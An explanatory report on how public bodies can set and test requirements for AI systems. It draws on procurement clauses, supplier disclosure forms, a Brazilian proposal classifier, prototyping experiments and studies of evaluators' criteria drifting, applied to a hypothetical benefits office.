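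They sort the requirements into five areas, for which the benefits office might write clauses like these:

| Area | Possible clause |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | The officer sees which facts raised an application's score most |
| Human oversight and control | An officer can overrule any flag and can refer an application that the model let through |
| User competence and cognitive load | The supplier trains every officer before launch |
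| Accountability and traceability | The system records the score, the model's version and the officer's decision |
| Adaptivity and predictability | The supplier changes the model or threshold only with the office's written approval |

The last clause would help with the risk that a new model interprets old instructions differently. Abbasi and colleagues warn that a supplier can provide a control that staff cannot use in practice, for example because they have too little time. An "overrule" button would satisfy the clause on human control even if officers had only 30 seconds for each application, so the office should test it with real officers and a normal workload. The proposal draws on earlier research and has not been tested in a trial, so nobody yet knows whether such clauses lead to better systems.

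Buyers also depend on what suppliers tell them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, created a form with 23 open questions for AI suppliers to answer. In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms received the top score for this. But 22 received the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images", and 21 contained no performance results. In one form, the supplier claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". In another, the supplier reported how much time the product saved, which is useful but does not measure its errors.

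The interviews help explain the gaps. Suppliers expected competitors to obtain their answers through public records laws, and many saw the form as a chance to advertise. Some had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it was trained on. Buyers did not always press for details. One city employee was interested only in how the AI solved the problem, not in how it worked. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation and relying on audits, trials or tests for the assessment itself.

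A supplier could truthfully have described the health algorithm as a tool for finding patients with complex needs, and a hospital would have had no reason to suspect that it predicted cost. The benefits office should therefore require bidders to name the target variable, explain who recorded it and for which cases, and let the office set the threshold. A bidder worried about competitors could answer in a confidential annex, as long as auditors can read it. If a bidder cannot answer because it built on another company's model, the office will have to rely on testing the system with its own past applications.

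## Does showing people a working system reveal more than asking them first?

If the benefits office tests a supplier's model on its own past applications, it will learn how often the model is wrong, and officers who see the flagged files may also object to things they never mentioned in interviews. Some developers therefore build a rough version early and let people react to it. A Brazilian government project shows how many requirements can emerge this way and how much can remain undecided.

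### A classifier that nobody had ordered

Since 2023, Brazilians have been able to propose policies on a national website and vote on one another's ideas. By March 2026 the site held more than 60,000 proposals, too many for officials to read and sort by hand. A national body for social participation owned the site, and a publicly funded team developed it. The team's data scientists built a program to sort proposals by theme, mainly so that managers could write reports and formal replies.

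*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* traces this classifier from January 2025 to March 2026. The researchers collected 43 project records, including task tickets, code changes, presentations and meeting notes, and interviewed six people who had worked on the project or overseen it. After merging statements that meant the same thing, they had 95 requirements and criteria. They counted an item as written down only if it appeared explicitly in a ticket or meeting note.

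| Kind of item | Found | Written down |
|---|---|---|
| What the system must do | 21 | 13 |
| Qualities and limits of the system | 12 | 6 |
| When to accept an output or a delivery | 23 | 13 |
| How to assess the system | 22 | 6 |
| What would make the project worthwhile | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 38 |

The researchers inferred the other 57 from code, presentations and similar evidence. The interviews added 21 that were not in the records.

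The government had not asked for AI, which is one reason nobody wrote down what would make the project worthwhile. AI was not in the agreed work plan, but the team offered it and the government body approved. The body's former director recalled an outside expectation that the site should have AI, "almost a certificate that you are riding the wave". Nobody had decided who would use the results. Technical staff on the development side were the first to record all 33 requirements in the table's first two rows, although the researchers had no documents from the government's side.

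Approval also brought the team little practical help. A coordinator described long negotiations over the processors the models needed with the state-owned company that hosted the site. By contrast, a WhatsApp feature that a new administration had made its top priority reportedly got its contract quickly.

### Categories without an owner

The data scientists began with topic modelling, in which a program groups texts that use similar words. This postponed the question of which themes the government wanted, but the groups were hard for managers to understand and for the team to score. The government body, the team and the site's moderators then passed a list of categories back and forth. When the list seemed almost finished, it was rejected outright on business grounds.

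The team resolved this deadlock by adopting a vocabulary that the federal administration already used to label its services and policies. The interviewees disagreed about who had suggested it. The former director thought it was the best one available in a usable form, though not a good one. Others liked it because managers knew the terms and the team could explain where the themes came from. Adopting the vocabulary also changed the technology, since the team could now train a classifier on proposals that people had labelled with official categories and measure how often its labels matched theirs.

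An existing list with official standing therefore settled the central requirement. The former director still complained that the list used the administration's language and not the citizen's, and no interviewee reported that anyone had tested the categories on the people who wrote the proposals.

### Easy to reject, hard to describe

People found it much easier to react to results than to describe what they wanted. Specialists who read a sample of proposals that the program had classified thought it was still very far from good enough, but didn't say what would be good enough. In a related project, a ministry agreed with the themes that a prototype had found in proposals for a climate plan. One team member then treated that output as the minimum standard for the team's own models. The prototype ran on commercial AI services, although the government wanted technology it could control.

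The former director reacted similarly when shown a table of results during a research interview. The director asked whether each proposal could have only one tag, and wondered how "domestic violence" related to "gender violence". The director thought almost every proposal involved several policies, while the team had allowed at most two categories for simplicity. But by the director's own account, people had discussed multiple tags before. Seeing the output revived a wish that the design had ignored, and a good record of the earlier discussion might have done the same with less effort.

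Connecting the classifier to the website exposed requirements of a different kind:

- The site's software expected three categories with a score for each, but received one category with three scores.
- The team had developed the model on graphics processors, which the hosting company's servers lacked.
- To label existing proposals, the program had to write to an audited database, and the team had no credentials for it.

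A manager would not have mentioned any of this in an interview about themes. The hosting company's engineers could have, but only if someone had thought to ask them.

The team never set an acceptance threshold. One political scientist on the team expected "a high hit rate" but said nobody had defined it. The data scientists reported an F1 score, which combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds. A colleague noticed that other people learned very little from this number. Managers looked at individual examples and asked whether they made sense, and there was also a political question of whether a release might damage the site's credibility. Nobody turned these judgements into a common test. When the electoral calendar blocked a release, the team considered the program ready, although nobody had measured its readiness. The researchers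 found no evidence that the final classifier was used or that anyone had checked whether it helped.

The first author was a machine-learning engineer on the team who also conducted the interviews and did most of the analysis. A second researcher reviewed the coding, but interviewees may have softened their criticism in front of a colleague. The researchers did not interview citizens or ministry managers, and did not ask specifically about bias, so the lack of discussion about it proves little. The study covers a single project and does not compare it with a similar one that started with careful interviews. It is good evidence that this team discovered many requirements by building the system, but weaker evidence that the team had to build it to discover them.

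### Police reports and prison healthcare

The Netherlands Police built a prototype, Police2Report, that uses AI to write police reports from transcripts of recordings. Van Vliet, Westerkamp and colleagues describe nine interviews about it in *Requirements Elicitation for Prototype-driven AI Engineering*. The ten interviewees included an interrogator, a legal adviser and an AI safety expert, and each interview ended with a full demonstration. The first phase produced 23 requirements: nine functions, four requirements for performance, eight for qualities such as accuracy, and two constraints. They included a link from the report to the original recording and user control over the final text. In later phases, interviewees looked for obstacles and solutions.

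They found two serious barriers. Nobody knew whether a generated report would be valid in the later stages of a criminal case, and the prototype sent data to outside companies, which was not allowed. Both discoveries were valuable, but a legal adviser could probably have raised them from a one-page description. Van Vliet and colleagues did not report separately which requirements came from the demonstrations, and they completed only one round. No suspects, victims or witnesses took part, although a mistake in a report could affect them most.

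A Swiss public healthcare department used a longer series of prototypes to develop a chatbot that would tell staff in correctional facilities which healthcare costs qualified for coverage, so that they would send fewer questions to a central team. *An Iterative Framework for AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Pechtor, 2026) follows the project through 11 rounds of development over 34 weeks. Staff had a working version to try by the third round. They asked questions in everyday language, while the source documents used official terms, and the chatbot struggled to match the two. Some documents were also so hard for the software to process that the department wrote new guidelines for preparing them.

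The prototype-led project found other problems later than it needed to. Around the tenth round, the department realised that its own IT staff lacked the skills to run the system, and decided to pay for outside support. Pechtor now recommends checking data, skills and ethics near the start.

About 20 representatives of correctional facilities saw a presentation of the chatbot and responded very positively. But Pechtor interviewed only three people, was testing a framework of his own design, and did not evaluate outcomes. The representatives' response shows that the idea appealed to likely users, but not that the chatbot's answers were correct or saved time.

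### Experiments with prototypes

None of these projects had a comparison group, but a 1982 experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, did. Barry Boehm and two colleagues ran it and published it in 1984. *Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) describes it alongside a follow-up from 1990. Seven small student teams had ten weeks to write the same program, which estimated the cost of software projects. Four teams wrote specifications first. The other three skipped the specifications and had to produce a prototype by the halfway point. In the follow-up, two Danish teams combined the methods, choosing at each stage whichever would deal with the largest remaining risk.

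| Average per team | Specification | Prototype | Both (1990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 | 743 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 | 4,786 |
| Functionality (0–10) | 6.08 | 4.78 | 7.17 |
| Robustness (0–10) | 5.13 | 3.89 | 7.84 |
| Ease of use (0–10) | 3.25 | 4.67 | 7.00 |
| Ease of learning (0–10) | 3.71 | 4.89 | 6.00 |

In the first experiment, prototyping and specifying earned almost the same total score, but prototyping took 45% less work. The prototyped programs were easier to use, while the specified ones did more and crashed less. *Specify First or Build First?*, Kwan and Berry's survey of such studies, adds that teams with a specification tended to accept an extra feature, treating it as just another sentence in the document. Teams with a prototype had a better idea of the work involved and promised to add the feature if they had time.

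The high scores for the combined method are less convincing than they look. The Danish students had better equipment and fewer other courses, worked longer and helped to design the experiment. There were also only five of them. More importantly for a public body, the researchers told all nine teams what the program was for and gave them its formulas, so the teams mostly had to design a user interface. The experiments show that prototypes help people make a program pleasant to use, but they didn't test whether prototypes help people decide what it should achieve.

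In studies of software companies, early prototypes were also associated with better results. Kwan and Berry describe research on 29 internet products, in which a panel of industry observers tended to rate a product higher the earlier its developers got market feedback. In a later comparison of 29 projects, teams that used early prototypes were more productive and had fewer defects reported by customers. The companies supplied the data themselves, and well-managed companies might be more likely both to use prototypes and to make good products.

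Prototypes may also help because they make a team think through the problem twice, whether or not anyone else sees the prototype. Berry and Wing (1984), in *Specifying and Prototyping*, point out that a team that first writes a specification also gets this second pass when it builds the final version. They suggest that the second pass may matter more than the choice of method. One case in Kwan and Berry's survey, which involved no prototype, fits this idea. A shortage of funds twice delayed a control system for a national power plant, and the analysts used the time to revise their requirements. They realised that a system based on their first version would have been close to impossible to deliver, and by the third version they had found that they could use existing software.

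Another case in the survey, however, supports asking first. A customer made a developer write 11 versions of a user manual for a drawing program before she started coding, and she still finished on time. But the customer had used earlier prototypes of the same program, which is partly why he knew what he wanted.

### Criteria that change as people grade

Rejecting a bad result is easier than describing a good one in advance, because a person only has to notice one fault instead of thinking of the ways the result could go wrong. Lindblom's car buyer similarly discovered while comparing cars that looks mattered. Seeing actual results is especially useful with language models, which can fail in ways that nobody expects.

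Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners judge the output of a model that had to pick out well-known names from tweets and describe each in a sentence. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the output, but they also had to grade some of it to work out their criteria. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, first rejected any answer in which one of the extracted names was not a proper noun. After seeing that many answers mixed proper nouns with other terms, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. The researchers call such changes *criteria drift*.

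When people add a criterion, they have usually learned something. Relaxing one is harder to interpret, because they may be discovering what they really want or getting used to what the model produces. The difference hardly matters for names in tweets. But suppose the officers in the benefits office first insist that every letter mention the right to appeal, then read 50 letters, a third of which omit it. If they then decide that only most letters should mention it, they have relaxed a legal duty to match what the software produces.

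*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, a follow-up by Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), gives some support to both interpretations. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services wrote criteria for a model's advice, first from the request alone and then after reading three answers. The criteria again changed once participants had read the answers. One dietitian, for example, ruled out two more diets after a model had recommended them. But the new criteria also increasingly resembled the answers. Experts who had begun with medical or teaching standards started to ask for the kind of bullet points and encouraging tone they had just seen.

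Before reading any answers, the dietitians each wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the patient follow-up questions and none about whether the advice was easy to understand. Afterwards, they averaged 0.6 about follow-up questions and 4.2 about ease of understanding. An office that collected criteria only after a demonstration might therefore hear a lot about presentation and less about what its experts wanted before they saw the system.

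Some apparent drift is just inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that one idea would appear in both. Their two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately (0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable. The team also used the first ratings to choose new ideas for each researcher. These seemed to be an improvement, but the difference disappeared once the team corrected for changes in the raters' standards.

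With little extra work, the benefits office could give its officers ten of the same applications again a few weeks later and check whether they make the same decisions. If an officer contradicts half of her earlier decisions, her latest criterion may reflect inconsistent judgment rather than a discovery about what she wants.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because the criteria depend partly on the output people see, and a new model produces new output. This remains a guess, since the practitioners in their study had at most 40 minutes, but it is plausible for a public body whose supplier updates the model every few months.

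### What a demonstration can hide

People who are shown a prototype mostly react to that prototype. Brazilian managers looking at a list of themes could say the themes were wrong, but they were less likely to ask whether the site needed a classifier. By the time people see a working system, its developers also have a reason to defend it, as Amsterdam's Participation Council found when it advised the city to stop Smart Check.

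People watching a demonstration can also mistake fluent output for useful output. If a letter to a claimant is polite and clear but gives the wrong deadline, someone who sees it for a minute in a meeting will mostly notice the tone and clarity. The choice of audience matters too, because executives who watch a demonstration, as they did with Sentinel, may not have to use the system themselves.

Rare harms are the most serious gap. Suppose that one application in 500, or 20 a year, comes from someone who has fled a violent home. If the office demonstrates the model on *n* applications chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is such a case is

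1 − (499/500)ⁿ

With 50 applications, the chance of including such a case is about 10%. With 300 it is 45%, and the office would need about 1,500 to reach 95%. Even if one appeared, someone would have to notice that the model had sent a letter to the wrong address. Including such cases deliberately is far more efficient, but the office can do this only if someone has already told it about them. The officer's interview revealed this exception without any software.

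A larger trial with real applicants would find more of these problems, but any harm would fall on the applicants, as it did in Amsterdam, where the pilot led to needless investigations of some people. The Swiss department reduced this risk by giving its chatbot no personal data. It could do so because the chatbot only answered questions about rules, but a model that selects benefit claims needs the personal data in them.

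### What to settle before building

The office can leave a decision until people have seen results if a mistake would be easy to correct and would harm nobody in the meantime. It should make the decision beforehand when someone outside the project has the authority to choose, or when staff might be tempted to lower a standard once they know what the model can do.

| Settle before building | Leave until people have seen results |
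|---|---|
| What the model is for, and who may change this | How the screen explains a flag |
| Legal duties, such as telling claimants how to appeal | The wording and layout of letters |
| Data the model may not use and actions it may not take | Which of the permitted facts are useful |
| Roughly how many needless checks are worth one more error found | The exact score at which officers check |
| Which harms would end the trial, and who would end it | Extra safeguards for cases nobody had thought of |

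The fourth row deals with a difficulty the Brazilian team never resolved, which is that nobody can sensibly promise 90% accuracy before knowing how hard the task is. But the managers can agree on the trade-off beforehand and decide on the exact score after they have seen results.

The Brazilian researchers suggest three more things to arrange before modelling starts: an owner for the categories, a sponsor who can deal with outside dependencies, and a way for the people who write the proposals to take part. These mostly concern people, and a prototype would not settle any of them.

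A rule against loosening criteria can prevent standards from slipping later. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes a method in which developers start with criteria from the product's documented design. After experts criticise real outputs, each criterion either stays as it is or becomes stricter, and new ones are added only where the criticism exposes a gap. The benefits office could apply this rule to everything in the left-hand column and let only the director or the city council relax an item.

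### What a trial should measure

The office can first try the model on old applications, including difficult ones that officers have picked out. It can then let the model score new applications while officers work as usual without seeing the scores. This delays nobody, though it can't show how officers will behave once they see the scores. The office needs a small live trial only after these two steps.

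In each stage, the office has to check some applications the model did not flag. Suppose the model scores 1,000 applications and flags 60, of which 30 contain errors. Being right about half its flags might look impressive in a demonstration. But if officers also check 100 of the other 940 at random and find six errors, there are probably about 56 errors among the 940, and the model has found only 30 of about 86. This estimate is rough, because six errors in 100 is consistent with anything from about 20 to 120 among the 940. Officers can do the random checks after families have received their money, so the checks don't delay payments.

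The office can tell whether the model is an improvement by comparing these figures with the same figures for applications that officers would have chosen without it. The office should also record how long households waited, how results differed between groups, and how often officers overruled the model and turned out to be right. Claimants can say whether they understood the letters.

The Brazilian researchers propose adding a field to every experiment report for any requirement the experiment revealed. The benefits office could use this field to record which application prompted the new requirement, who asked for it and who approved it. If the officers have changed their criteria during the trial, the final test should use applications none of them has seen. Otherwise the model might pass only because the officers have adjusted their standards to its output.
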